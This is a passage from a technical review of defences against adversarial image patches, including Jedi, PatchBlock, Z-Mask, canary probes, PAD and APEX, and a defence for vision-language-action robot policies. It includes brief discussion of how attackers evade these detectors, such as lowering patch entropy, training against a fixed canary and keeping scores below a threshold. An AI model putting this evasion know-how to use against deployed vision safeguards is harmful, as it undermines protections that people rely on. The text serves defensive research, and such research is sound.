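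In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared 50 by 50 pixel crops of natural photographs with crops of adversarial patches and found that the patches had at least about 30% higher entropy on average. When they trained a patch from a plain starting image using Brown and colleagues' method, its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and ended close to that of random noise. They attribute the high entropy to the attacker's need to pack a lot of information into a small area to fool a model on many images.

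Jedi slides a window over the image and records the entropy at each position. It keeps the positions whose entropy exceeds

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The defender sets w₁ according to how many false alarms are acceptable, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. With invented values of μ = 5 bits, σ = 0.8, w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, the threshold is 5.8 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues tried a fixed threshold first, but outdoor scenes vary too much for one value to suit them all.

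The surviving positions usually cover only part of the patch. Jedi removes isolated specks, then passes the map to an autoencoder network trained to reconstruct a whole region from an incomplete one. The autoencoder outputs the mask, and Jedi inpaints the masked area from the pixels around it.

Busy backgrounds cause false alarms because their entropy overlaps with that of patches. Suppose that entropy in clean windows is normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of clean windows then exceed it. A 1,280 by 720 pixel frame holds 350 non-overlapping windows of 50 by 50 pixels, so an average scene produces about 8 false detections. In a scene whose mean is one standard deviation higher, about 16% of windows exceed the threshold, producing about 56 false detections. Raising the threshold for that scene removes many of these false detections but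 also makes a moderately noisy patch easier to miss.

Tarchoun and colleagues rely partly on the speck filter to remove naturally high-entropy detections, which are scattered because they occur mostly along edges. This should work for the outline of a building, but a hedge or a crowd is harder to filter out because its high-entropy windows lie side by side and can form a region as compact as a patch.

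Jedi can be used without knowing where the patch is or which model it targets, but it needs other information in advance. *SpaNN* (2025) includes a version of Jedi that raises an alarm if inpainting changes the model's output. This version's inputs include entropy statistics from clean images, the trained autoencoder and a second threshold for the autoencoder's output. The autoencoder also builds in assumptions about the patch, because Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks showing the most likely positions, sizes and shapes. Its single hidden layer has 100 units, so it reduces every mask to 100 numbers. It can output irregular outlines, but will probably do best on those similar to its training masks. Whether Jedi can handle a tilted patch therefore depends on whether the training masks included tilted ones.

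In three of the four localisation tests, Jedi's masks reached an IoU above 0.5 for 87% to 93% of patches. The fourth test used naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, on photographs of pedestrians. Jedi located only 38.8% of these patches, while LGS located 73.1%. This is surprising because Tarchoun and colleagues present resistance to naturalistic patches as a main advantage of entropy. They still report that Jedi undid up to 76% of successful naturalistic attacks, so recovery may not have required an accurate mask.

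LGS's lead may not hold generally either. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) used LGS as an alarm and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1. On photographs of printed patches aimed at the YOLOv2 detector, LGS scored 0.84 against a conventional patch and 0.18 against a naturalistic one.

An attacker can also deliberately lower a patch's entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues trained patches under an entropy limit and found that these escaped detection but lost much of their effect on the model. This is better evidence for entropy as a signal than the localisation scores are, since it suggests that evading detection weakens the attack.

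### PatchBlock: outliers on small devices

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference set because it compares each part of an image with the rest of the same image, whereas Jedi compares each window with statistics from other images. PatchBlock cuts the image into chunks 50 pixels wide and measures each chunk's mutual information with its neighbours, which is roughly how much knowing the pixel values in one chunk helps predict those in the other.

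PatchBlock then looks for unusual chunks with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that keep splitting the data in two until each item is alone. Unusual items take fewer splits to isolate. For example, among the values 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 9, a single random cut between 2 and 9 has a 96% chance of isolating the 9, but no single cut can isolate the 2.1. PatchBlock chooses its cuts to separate the data as cleanly as possible, which is faster than cutting at random.

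PatchBlock ranks the chunks and treats a fixed share of them, apparently the top 1%, as suspicious. It simplifies those chunks with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Dropping the weakest patterns leaves 85% to 90% of the information in each chunk.

The method needs no training on patches and can flag a region of any shape that 50-pixel chunks can form, but it assumes the patch is small enough to be an outlier. PatchBlock treats a fixed share of chunks, which limits how much of a large patch it can treat and means it also alters part of every clean image. Small patches are also a problem. The detection tests used images of 416 by 416 pixels, and when the corridor frame is shrunk to that width, the patch at 9 m is only 10 pixels wide and covers about 4% of a chunk's area.

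Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on a laptop and two Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. The defence runs on the CPU while the vision model runs on the GPU. For the detection task, they used YOLOv4 to find people in INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs.

| Device | Accuracy under attack, ResNet-50 classifier: without → with PatchBlock | Time per image, classification | Time per image, detection (INRIA) |
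|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 3.0% → 68.7% | 0.07 s | 0.33 s |
| Jetson Orin | 3.0% → 68.0% | 0.20 s | 0.78 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 3.1% → 66.0% | 0.32 s | 1.38 s |

The paper describes these speeds as feasible for real-time use, but at 1.38 seconds per image, a person walks nearly 2 m between processed frames. PatchBlock is still much faster than Jedi, taking 0.32 seconds per image to Jedi's 1.13 in one comparison.

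On INRIA, PatchBlock raised the detection score from 14.28% to 92.86% on every device. These percentages correspond to 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests a small test set. The paper claims little loss of accuracy on clean images but gives no separate figure for clean images after treatment. It assumes the attacker knows the defence but reports no attack designed to keep a patch from standing out.

### Over-activation and concepts inside the model

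The model's internal activity can show whether a region is affecting the output, which matters more to a defender than whether the region looks unusual, and pixel statistics can only show the latter. Internal activity may reveal a patch's effect even when the patch resembles a flower.

Real objects also affect the model's output, which makes it harder to locate patches by their influence. Naseer and colleagues tested digital watermarking, an earlier defence that finds the region with the most influence on a classifier and processes it before classification. In an image without a patch, that region is often the object itself, and the defence cut accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 75.6% to 52.8%.

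Z-Mask, which Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, detects abnormally strong activity inside the network. It expresses each internal activation as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its mean on clean images. If an activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and then reaches 5, its z-score is (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6. A patch has to outweigh all the evidence from the real object, so it tends to produce a cluster of unusually high activations. Z-Mask finds these clusters in both early and late layers and combines them into a mask over the image. The mask can have any shape that the layers' resolution allows. The defender needs clean images for the statistics and access to the model's internals, but does not need to know the patch's size or position.

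The concept-based masking of Mehrotra and colleagues, described in the previous section, also uses the model's internals. It derives a set of concepts for each class from images that the classifier assigns to that class. For a new image, it uses the concepts of the predicted class. If a patch makes the classifier label a banana as a toaster, the method uses the toaster concepts, which should be most active on the patch.

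Choosing how many concepts to blur involves the same trade-off between removing patches and preserving real objects. When Mehrotra and colleagues blurred 10% of the pixels for each concept, accuracy against the smallest patches rose from 92.0% with one concept to 95.6% with two, then fell to 93.2% with five. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.0% with one concept to 91.2% with five. The blurred region can take any shape on the classifier's coarse grid, but the defence needs reference images for every class. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could manipulate the concept activations and that the blur may land next to the patch instead of on it.

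### Defensive probe patches

Feng and colleagues test for an adversarial patch by adding their own trained patch to the image. A hiding attack only has to push a person's score below the detection threshold, so a box with a low score usually remains in the detector's raw output. For YOLO detectors, the defence looks for unreported boxes that score above 0.05 and places a small trained patch in or next to each one.

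The defence uses two kinds of image. A canary, such as an altered picture of a zebra, is fragile, so the detector should recognise it in a clean scene but miss it near an adversarial patch. The defence raises an alarm if the canary is missing from the new output. A woodpecker counteracts the patch, and the defence raises an alarm if the new output contains a person who was absent before. If the first run leaves no suspicious boxes, the defence treats the image as clean.

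The size of a defensive patch is fixed in pixels. Feng and colleagues tried sizes from 20 to 200 pixels to choose one for each detector. These are the sizes of the defender's patch, not the attacker's, so the results do not show how the defence copes with adversarial patches of different sizes. The F1 scores for canaries were:

| Detector | 20 px | 60 px | 80 px | 120 px | 200 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
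| Faster R-CNN | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.303 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.897 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.039 | 0.295 |
| YOLOR | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.924 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.880 | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 0.715 |

Canaries of almost any size work on YOLOv2 and YOLOR, but a 120-pixel canary is nearly useless on YOLOv4. This is another dependence on scale that a defender has to measure separately for each detector. The woodpecker's score also varies with its size, rising on YOLOR from 0.504 at 20 pixels to 0.954 at 140. In a preliminary trial, Feng and colleagues scaled the woodpecker with the suspicious box, which improved its F1 score by about 2%.

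In the main test, which covered both hiding and altering attacks, the combined defence scored 0.964 on 8,760 attacked images and raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean ones. It processed about ten images per second. Feng and colleagues varied the patches' positions, sizes and angles to get as many successful attacks as they could, but did not report results separately by size or angle. In a smaller test with three to eight patches per image, the defence caught 149 of 150 attacks.

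An attacker who knows about a single fixed canary can train a patch to evade it, and this worked on 338 of 488 images. When the defence chose at random among three canaries and two positions, none of the 488 attacks succeeded. An attacker can also push the score for every trace of the person below 0.05, so that the defence never places a canary. In a trial on 40 images, this required patches about as large as the person, up from about a fifth of the person's area.

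The defence only raises an alarm and doesn't output a mask, so it can't supply the region that a repair step would need. It needs the detector, the class of object to protect and training examples of one known attack in advance. It carries over to other attacks, but less reliably to other objects. When the targets were bicycles, a canary trained for people scored 0.786, compared with 0.920 for one trained for bicycles.

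### Suppressing the patch's effect inside a robot policy

A defence can also correct the model's internal activity and leave the image unchanged. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tried this on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attack patch makes the robot deviate from the correct movements.

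To find out what the patch changes, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features chosen from many. They switched a patch on and off during simulated tasks and picked the feature whose strength followed the patch most consistently. A separate linear classifier, called a probe, reads the model's activity at an earlier or the same layer and decides whether a patch is present. If it is, the defence changes each internal vector h to

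h′ = h − λzd

where z is the strength of the chosen feature, d is its direction in the model's internal space and λ sets how much of it to remove. In the main tests λ was between 0.2 and 0.3, so the defence removed only part of the feature.

This avoids masking the patch and guessing what lay behind it. The defence doesn't need the patch's size, shape or position as an input, but it depends on the patch's appearance, because the probe learns from examples of a particular patch. A probe trained on the optimised patch detected every frame with a random-noise patch but only 5.7% of frames with a white patch and 2.2% with a black one.

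The main gains were small. When the patch appeared ten times per task, for ten frames each time, the success rate of the π0.5 model rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. When it appeared three times, the rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2%. Each rate comes from 500 attempts, so chance alone could explain a difference of two or three percentage points. A version given the exact timing of the patch reached only 29.2% in the ten-appearance test, less than the version with the imperfect probe, which also suggests that part of the gain was due to chance. For the smaller SmolVLA model, the gains were about one percentage point, and success on clean tasks fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

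The method did better against an ordinary picture of a robot gripper, which Horiba and colleagues had not optimised as an attack. Using a probe trained on that picture, the defence raised π0.5's success rate from 4.4% to 33.6% when the picture appeared ten times. But when the optimised patch stayed in view throughout the task, as a sticker on a table would, the defence lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. Perfect detection would not have helped, since suppressing the feature in every frame lowered the rate further, to 7.4%.

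## Locating patches by their mismatch with the surroundings

An attacker usually creates a patch separately from the scene around it, then pastes it into an image file or prints it and holds it up to a camera. PAD and APEX look for traces of this separate origin by comparing each part of an image with the parts next to it. Unlike Jedi and Z-Mask, they don't need statistics from clean images.

Jing and colleagues built PAD on two such traces, which they call semantic independence and spatial heterogeneity. Semantic independence means that the patch's content cannot be predicted from its surroundings. Spatial heterogeneity means that the patch differs from the rest of the picture in image quality.

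### Mutual information between neighbouring windows

PAD measures semantic independence with mutual information. For two windows A and B of an image, it is

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once B is known. If B determines A completely, nothing remains and the mutual information equals H(A). If B is no help at all, it is zero.

To calculate the mutual information between two windows, PAD pairs each pixel in one with the pixel in the same place in the other and counts how often each pair of values occurs. Suppose the first window has pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1 and the second has 5, 5, 9, 9. Each pixel in the second window determines the matching pixel in the first, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the second window is 5, 9, 5, 9 instead, each combination occurs once, so knowing a pixel in the second window doesn't help predict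 the one in the first, and the mutual information is 0.

PAD slides a window over the image and calculates the mutual information between each window and its neighbours above, below, left and right. The average of these values is the window's heat value. Windows at the edge of the image have only two or three neighbours.

This is meant to compare the patch with its surroundings, but most of the comparisons inside a large patch are between two parts of the patch. Suppose the windows are 16 pixels wide and don't overlap. In the corridor example from earlier sections, the patch at 3 m is 93 pixels wide, so it holds about 6 by 6 windows. Comparing each of those 36 windows with its four neighbours gives 144 comparisons, of which only 24 are with windows outside the patch. At 9 m, the patch holds about 2 by 2 windows, and half of the comparisons are with windows outside it. The score therefore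 depends more on the surroundings when the patch is farther away, even though PAD doesn't take the patch's size as an input.

### Differences after recompression

PAD detects the difference in image quality with a forensic technique for studying doctored photographs. JPEG compression cuts an image into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. Larger steps give smaller files but lower image quality.

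If a patch and its background have different compression histories, recompressing the whole image changes them by different amounts, because the effect of rounding depends on any earlier rounding. If compression with a step of 10 has already rounded a pattern's strength to 40, compressing it again with a step of 10 changes nothing. A step of 12 gives 40/12 = 3.33, which rounds to 3, so the strength becomes 3 × 12 = 36. A pattern already rounded to 36 with a step of 12 stays at 36 when compressed again with that step, but a step of 10 moves it to 40.

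PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and records the squared change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels. It then smooths and rescales the result to get a second heat map. The patch may appear brighter or darker than the scene, because each area changes least at the setting closest to the one at which it was previously compressed. Jing and colleagues explain this but don't specify which quality settings they use or how they combine the results.

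The trace is strong when a researcher pastes a freshly generated patch into an old photograph. It should be much weaker when someone holds a printed patch in front of a camera, because the camera compresses patch and scene together. Any remaining difference must come from the printing, the lighting or the amount of detail in the pattern. Jing and colleagues expected this, and their results below support it.

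### From heat maps to a mask

PAD turns the two heat maps into a mask in four steps:

1. **Fusion.** It rescales each map to run from 0 to 255 and averages them with equal weight.
2. **Threshold.** It finds the 80th percentile of the fused map and sets everything below it to zero, which leaves the hottest 20% of pixels.
3. **Clean-up.** It applies an opening, a closing and another opening. An opening erases anything too narrow to hold a small square called the kernel, and a closing fills gaps narrower than the kernel.
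4. **Matching.** SAM outlines every region in the image. PAD masks each region if more than half of its area lies on the cleaned-up map.

The percentile adapts the threshold to each image, so PAD needs no cutoff learned from clean photographs. But 20% of the pixels therefore pass in every image, with or without a patch. When the image is clean, PAD relies on the clean-up and on SAM to discard them. According to Jing and colleagues, these pixels are usually scattered in clean images, so the openings erase them.

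PAD matches the heat map to SAM's regions using IoA, which divides the overlap by the area of the SAM region. This keeps the defence from deleting a whole person because of a patch on their shirt. Suppose the patch covers 8,711 pixels, its wearer covers 57,000, and the heat map correctly marks 7,000 pixels of the patch. SAM may outline both the patch and the person. The IoA is 7,000/8,711 = 0.80 for the patch and 7,000/57,000 = 0.12 for the person, so PAD removes only the patch, by filling the masked area with black.

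This step gives PAD sharp outlines of any shape or orientation, but it depends on SAM segmenting the patch as a separate region. If SAM merges the patch with the shirt, even a perfect heat map may not match any of the regions it produces.

### How well PAD finds patches

Jing and colleagues tested PAD mainly on 288 INRIA photographs, with the same settings for every patch. They count a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it. The table gives this localisation recall for some of their patches, along with the Faster R-CNN detector's mAP. The DPATCH patches sit in a corner of the image. The printable and naturalistic ones appear on nearly every visible pedestrian, so an image may contain several, including very small ones.

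| Patch | Recall: SAC | Recall: Jedi | Recall: PAD | mAP: no defence → PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPATCH, 75 px | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 52.5% → 96.4% |
| DPATCH, 100 px | 100% | 40.6% | 100% | 3.8% → 96.3% |
| Printable, "OBJ" | 33.7% | 28.9% | 85.9% | 50.4% → 84.6% |
| Printable, "Upper" | 35.7% | 34.0% | 64.5% | 50.0% → 89.0% |
| Naturalistic, P1 | 1.3% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 60.7% → 68.4% |
| Naturalistic, P4 | 29.7% | 34.8% | 81.5% | 73.5% → 87.6% |
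| Naturalistic, P6 | 0.9% | 33.2% | 70.8% | 47.7% → 83.2% |

This recall is the share of the patch's area that the mask covers, so a mask over the entire image would score 100%. Jing and colleagues point out that such a mask would ruin the mAP, so the two columns should be read together. PAD leads SAC by a large margin on both measures for naturalistic patches, which supports Jing and colleagues' argument that a network trained on noisy patches will miss patches that look like ordinary pictures.

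PAD's own results vary widely, though. It found less than a third of the P1 patches, and with the YOLOv5s detector it raised mAP against P1 only from 36.0% to 42.0%. Its results also depend on the photographs. In the supplement, Jing and colleagues tried a patch called T-SEA against YOLOv2. PAD raised mAP from 17.1% to 74.9% on INRIA, but only from 10.6% to 30.9% on photographs of people from COCO, a large set of everyday scenes. It was still the best of the four defences they tried there.

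On clean INRIA images, PAD raised or lowered mAP by less than half a point on the three detectors in the main comparison. This suggests that PAD does little harm to person detection, but it doesn't show whether PAD erases signs, bags or cars, because the test scores only people.

Jing and colleagues also tested each heat map alone against five patches, using the YOLOv8n detector. Averaging their results gives 78.6% mAP for mutual information, 84.0% for recompression and 84.4% for both together. Adding mutual information to recompression therefore raised the average by only 0.4 points on these pasted patches.

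Mutual information did better than recompression on photographs of printed patches. APRICOT is a set of 1,011 photographs, each containing a printed patch that makes a detector report an object that isn't there. The patches vary in size, shape, position, viewing angle and lighting. With both maps, PAD cut the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN to 2.27%. The rate was 3.03% with mutual information alone and 4.54% with recompression alone. These rates would match 3, 4 and 6 successes out of 132, so the difference between the two maps may be only two photographs. Mutual information alone also gave a lower rate than recompression alone on three other detectors, and both rates were zero on the fifth.

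On APRICOT, the attack success rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with SAC than with PAD, but SAC had trained on APRICOT images with accurate patch outlines. PAD came impressively close without them. However, an appearing attack is a fairly easy test for a defence that erases things, because erasing the patch also removes the false object, and the detector doesn't have to recover a person from what remains. The attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the defence erases too much.

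### APEX: searching inside low-confidence boxes

PAD ranks all the pixels in the frame together, so hedges, shop windows and other parts of the scene can outrank a small patch. APEX deals with this by searching only around people the detector finds with low confidence. Wang and colleagues took the idea from Feng and colleagues' defensive patches, which also start from boxes that score too low for the detector to report. APEX keeps every box that scores at least 0.1 for the protected class, merges overlapping boxes, favouring larger ones, and analyses each resulting crop separately.

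Suppose the person in the corridor has a box 1.7 m high and 0.5 m wide. At 9 m, the 28 cm patch takes up 0.11% of the frame but 9.2% of that box. At 3 m it takes up 0.95% of the frame and still 9.2% of the box, because patch and person change size together. As long as the whole person is in view, cropping removes most of the effect of distance, but distant patches still lose detail.

It also ties the defence to the detector it is meant to protect. If no box reaches 0.1, APEX never looks at that part of the image. Wang and colleagues counted how many people YOLOv3 still finds at different thresholds:

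| Box threshold | INRIA | COCO | FLIR (infrared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 98.9% | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 (APEX's setting) | 96.8% | 80.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.15 | 89.1% | 68.0% | 78.4% |

At APEX's setting of 0.1, 1,709 of the 8,939 people in the COCO images get no box. A patch on one of these people can escape analysis unless it falls inside someone else's crop. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 to limit the number of crops and so the processing time. They also discard crops smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. This matters less because a box 0.5 m wide shrinks to 16 pixels only at about 31 m, where the patch is 9 pixels wide.

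Within each crop, APEX builds two heat maps. For the blur map, it applies a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, removing fine natural texture such as grass. Wang and colleagues reason that the coarse colour blocks of a patch survive the blur. APEX then calculates mutual information between neighbouring blocks, as PAD does, and multiplies it by 1 + 0.5h, where h is the local entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1. This raises the values by up to 50% in the busiest areas.

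The boundary map is meant to detect patches that resemble their background in colour and texture but have sharp or ragged edges. APEX measures the strength and direction of the gradient at every pixel at three image scales, then applies a Laplacian, which compares each value with those around it. Along a straight edge, the direction stays constant, so its Laplacian is close to zero. At a corner or on a jagged outline, the direction changes abruptly and the map has high values.

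As printed, this calculation depends on the orientation of the edge. Directions of 179° and −179° are two degrees apart, but subtracting them as ordinary numbers gives 358. A little noise on an edge whose gradient points that way would therefore produce a strong false response, and turning the edge by 90 degrees would remove that response. An implementation can easily correct for this.

APEX averages the two maps and keeps the top 15% of pixels in the crop. After removing small specks, it masks each SAM region that has more than 70% of its area in the remaining pixels. It then widens the mask slightly and uses a pretrained inpainting model to fill the masked area.

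### APEX's results

Wang and colleagues tested eight kinds of patch on five detectors, and APEX had the highest mAP in 37 of the 40 combinations. The table compares APEX with PAD. The mAP figures are for YOLOv3, and a patch counts as found when the IoU between mask and patch exceeds 0.5.

| Patch | Recall: PAD | Recall: APEX | mAP: no defence | mAP: PAD | mAP: APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (conventional) | 60.4% | 78.6% | 24.3% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
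| AdvPatch (conventional) | 68.9% | 82.4% | 38.5% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| TC-EGA (conventional) | 65.4% | 74.6% | 41.4% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 48.2% | 71.3% | 22.5% | 65.4% | 78.6% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 47.7% | 67.8% | 23.3% | 74.4% | 81.3% |
| LAP (naturalistic) | 40.0% | 62.3% | 15.7% | 60.2% | 76.8% |
| Bulb (infrared) | 50.6% | 70.7% | 31.4% | 53.4% | 72.4% |
| QR Code (infrared) | 45.4% | 66.4% | 18.4% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

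Locating conventional patches more accurately did little to improve detection. APEX's recall on T-SEA patches was 18 percentage points higher than PAD's, but its mAP was only half a point higher. PAD's looser masks evidently cover enough of a conventional patch to disable it. On naturalistic and infrared patches, APEX had higher recall and its mAP was also 7 to 19 points higher, which is the stronger evidence for its design.

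PAD's recall is lower here than in its own paper, partly because the test is stricter. A mask that covers a patch completely but is three times as large passes Jing and colleagues' test but fails this one, because its IoU is only 0.33. GNAP patches are made by the same method as Jing and colleagues' naturalistic patches, on which PAD's recall averaged 66%.

Wang and colleagues also built three difficult test sets: patches smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, patches with irregular outlines, and patches that blend into the background. They report that APEX did much better than SAC, Jedi and PAD on all three, and that SAC failed completely. The irregular patches were three flower shapes from a single attack. For the third set, they selected patches and backgrounds that both had high entropy and many edges, so it tests busy patches on busy backgrounds rather than patches that match the colours or pattern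 around them.

A further test used a dataset of 63,636 street scenes taken in sun, rain, fog and darkness, with patches attached to pedestrians and other objects. APEX's average recall was 71.9%, compared with 62.2% for PAD, 43.9% for Jedi and 39.2% for SAC.

### False positives and the work of each module

For false positives, Wang and colleagues count the images in which the wrongly masked area exceeds a threshold of 1%, 3% or 5% of the image. APEX raises noticeably more false alarms at 1% than at the looser settings. Even the 1% threshold is generous, because in a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels it amounts to 9,216 pixels, slightly more than the corridor patch covers at 3 m. A defence could erase someone's face at that distance without the image counting as a false positive.

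Wang and colleagues then switched off one module at a time. Each cell gives recall, false positive rate and mAP.

| Module switched off | Conventional patches | Naturalistic patches | Infrared patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% / 5.6% / 88.5% | 67.8% / 11.5% / 77.2% | 66.4% / 19.5% / 63.1% |
| Cropping | 75.7% / 7.9% / 82.6% | 62.7% / 15.4% / 73.4% | 62.6% / 18.3% / 59.4% |
| Blur map | 61.9% / 1.3% / 71.4% | 53.6% / 6.0% / 67.9% | 60.1% / 12.6% / 58.7% |
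| Boundary map | 93.7% / 24.0% / 80.2% | 76.2% / 32.8% / 72.1% | 68.2% / 35.9% / 56.9% |

APEX uses the blur map to find patches and the boundary map mainly to limit what it masks. Without the boundary map, it finds more patches of every kind, but it also masks so much else that the detector does worse. Removing cropping lowers mAP by 4 to 6 points, a smaller drop than the emphasis on signal dilution might suggest. Cropping may help more with the smallest patches than this average shows, but the ablation has no separate results for them.

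The method is less reliable on images full of patch-like patterns. Wang and colleagues pasted patches into 1,529 paintings of people in styles such as Impressionism and Cubo-Futurism. APEX cut the attack success rate from 71.5% to 17.7%, but its false positive rate was 27.5%. It often masked the faces in Mechanistic Cubist paintings. Brushwork can look much like a patch, and a detector trained on photographs often misses painted people, so the crops are often wrong too.

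Three other failures are more relevant to a security camera. Very low light hides the patch from both APEX and human observers. Too strong a blur erases the patch from infrared images. APEX can also fail on a patch shaped like a person when only part of the wearer's body is in view, because the segmentation then fails to distinguish the patch from the person.

### How large or small a patch can be

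Neither defence needs the patch's size as an input, but the settings still limit what they can remove. PAD keeps 20% of the pixels and masks a SAM region only if more than half of it lies on those pixels. Even if every one of them falls on the patch, the largest region that can match is

0.20 / 0.5 = 40% of the image

For APEX, the same division gives 0.15/0.7, or about 21% of a crop.

PAD's limit is rarely a problem. In the corridor, the patch covers 40% of the frame only when it is within about 46 cm of the lens. APEX's limit is easier to reach in ordinary use because it applies to a crop, which is far smaller than the frame. At 1 m, the frame shows only 72 cm of the person's height, so the crop is 500 by 720 pixels and the patch fills 21.8% of it, just over the limit. However, APEX did well at 1 m in Wang and colleagues' own physical test, which used a different camera.

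Both limits are best cases, and they halve if half of the hottest pixels fall on something else, such as a striped sleeve or a bookshelf behind the person. APEX could then match regions of up to 10.7% of the crop, barely more than the 9.2% that the corridor patch occupies. Several patches in one image or crop also share the same allowance.

In practice the limits are less rigid than the division suggests. SAM may split a patch into pieces, such as a printed dog and the lawn behind it, and each piece has to pass the test separately, so a patch that is too large to match as a whole can still lose some of its pieces. The closing step can also enlarge the heat map beyond 20%, though the openings around it shrink the map.

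PAD's clean-up limits how small a patch it can locate. In the supplement, Jing and colleagues set the basic kernel width to the shorter side of the image divided by 80. The first opening uses twice that width and the last opening three times. In a 720-pixel frame the widths are 9, 18 and 27 pixels, so the last opening erases any hot area that can't hold an upright 27-pixel square. The corridor patch is 31 pixels wide at 9 m and survives, but beyond about 10.4 m it is too small.

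Tilting the patch shortens that distance. The largest upright square that fits inside a square of side s tilted by an angle θ has side s/(cos θ + sin θ). At 45 degrees, a patch must be 38 pixels wide to hold a 27-pixel square, and the corridor patch appears that wide only up to about 7.3 m away. The real cutoff will be somewhat farther away for both upright and tilted patches, because windows that straddle the edge spread the hot area beyond the patch. Still, a patch that PAD finds when its wearer stands upright could disappear from the map when the wearer leans over, and no step in the pipeline would correct for this.

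### Whether a patch shares little information with its surroundings, or a lot

Both papers start from the claim that a patch shares little information with its surroundings. Wang and colleagues write that mutual information "decreases drastically" there. Yet the printed formulas for both defences use mutual information itself as the heat value and then keep the highest values. Together, the claim and formulas imply that the defences discard the patch and keep its surroundings, which clearly did not happen in the tests.

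One explanation is that the programs invert the map's values in a step that the papers leave out, and some of the papers' wording suggests this. In the supplement, Jing and colleagues describe an "independence" map on which shelves full of goods score low because neighbouring shelves are related. Wang and colleagues worry that flat backgrounds, which have low mutual information, will cause false positives. Under their formula as printed, a blank wall scores zero, so it could not be a false positive.

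The other explanation is that patches really do score high, because the calculation overestimates mutual information in busy areas. Take two windows of 16 by 16 pixels and fill each with random noise, independently, using 256 grey levels. Neither tells us anything about the other, so the true mutual information is 0. The calculation is equivalent to

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the pixel pairs. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs, and their true entropy is 16 bits. But the windows supply only 256 pairs, nearly all of them different, and 256 different items can't show more than 8 bits of entropy. The entropy of each window comes out at about 7.2 bits, a little under the true 8, because some grey levels don't occur by chance. The result is 7.2 + 7.2 − 8.0, or about 6.4 bits, for two windows that have nothing in common.

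Smooth scenery can't score that high even when neighbouring windows match perfectly. If a window of sky contains eight grey levels in equal numbers, its entropy is 3 bits, and the mutual information can't exceed that. The calculation would therefore rank pure noise above a sky that is completely predictable from its surroundings. Larger windows reduce the error, but two independent patches of noise still score about 4.6 bits with windows of 50 by 50 pixels. Grouping the values into 16 grey levels works better and brings the error for the small windows down to about 0.7 bits. APEX uses 16 levels for its entropy map but keeps all 256 for mutual information.

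When developing PatchBlock, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high mutual information over patches, which gives this explanation some outside support. However, they describe their measure in one passage as comparing neighbouring chunks, as PAD does, and in another as comparing the colour channels within a chunk, which would give no information about the surroundings. APEX's ablation is also consistent with the explanation. Without the boundary map, the blur map finds many patches but raises many false alarms, as expected of a map that responds to busy texture in general.

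If the overestimate is what makes patches stand out, PAD's mutual information map is close to an entropy map like Jedi's, and its lower sensitivity to busy backgrounds must come from another part of the pipeline. The shelf example counts against this, because the entropy map had high values there while PAD's stayed fairly low. Both explanations are based on the published formulas and descriptions and have not been checked against the code that each group released. The instructions Jing and colleagues published with their code cover only how to run it.

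Shuffling the pixels in one of the two windows could show how much of a patch's score comes from shared information, because it destroys any real relationship between the windows but leaves each window's entropy unchanged. If the score hardly drops after shuffling, most of it did not come from shared information. Subtracting the shuffled score from the original would also give a less biased measure, but would require more computation.

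### Tuned settings and adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues call APEX zero-shot because it doesn't train on patches, but they used patches to choose its settings. They tried five values for each of four settings (the percentile, the SAM threshold, the balance between the two maps and the width of the blur) and kept the best of the 625 combinations. Calculating recall for each combination requires images with known patch locations.

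The winning combination had a recall of 96.7% in that search, far above the 62% to 82% in the main tests, so the search must have used easier images or a looser measure. Recall stayed above 92% across the search, but the F1 score varied widely, mainly with the percentile, because a lower percentile lets through more false positives. Colour images did better with more weight on the blur map and infrared images with more on the boundary map, so the equal weighting is a compromise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated settings may need further tuning.

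Jing and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks pose little threat to PAD, but they did not test any. They reason that an attacker would have to match both the image quality and the content of the surroundings, which a patch printed in advance could not do because surroundings differ from scene to scene. Their own results weaken this argument, since they show that the quality difference fades once a camera photographs the patch. A patch also doesn't have to match its surroundings perfectly to escape, because PAD removes only the hottest regions of the image.

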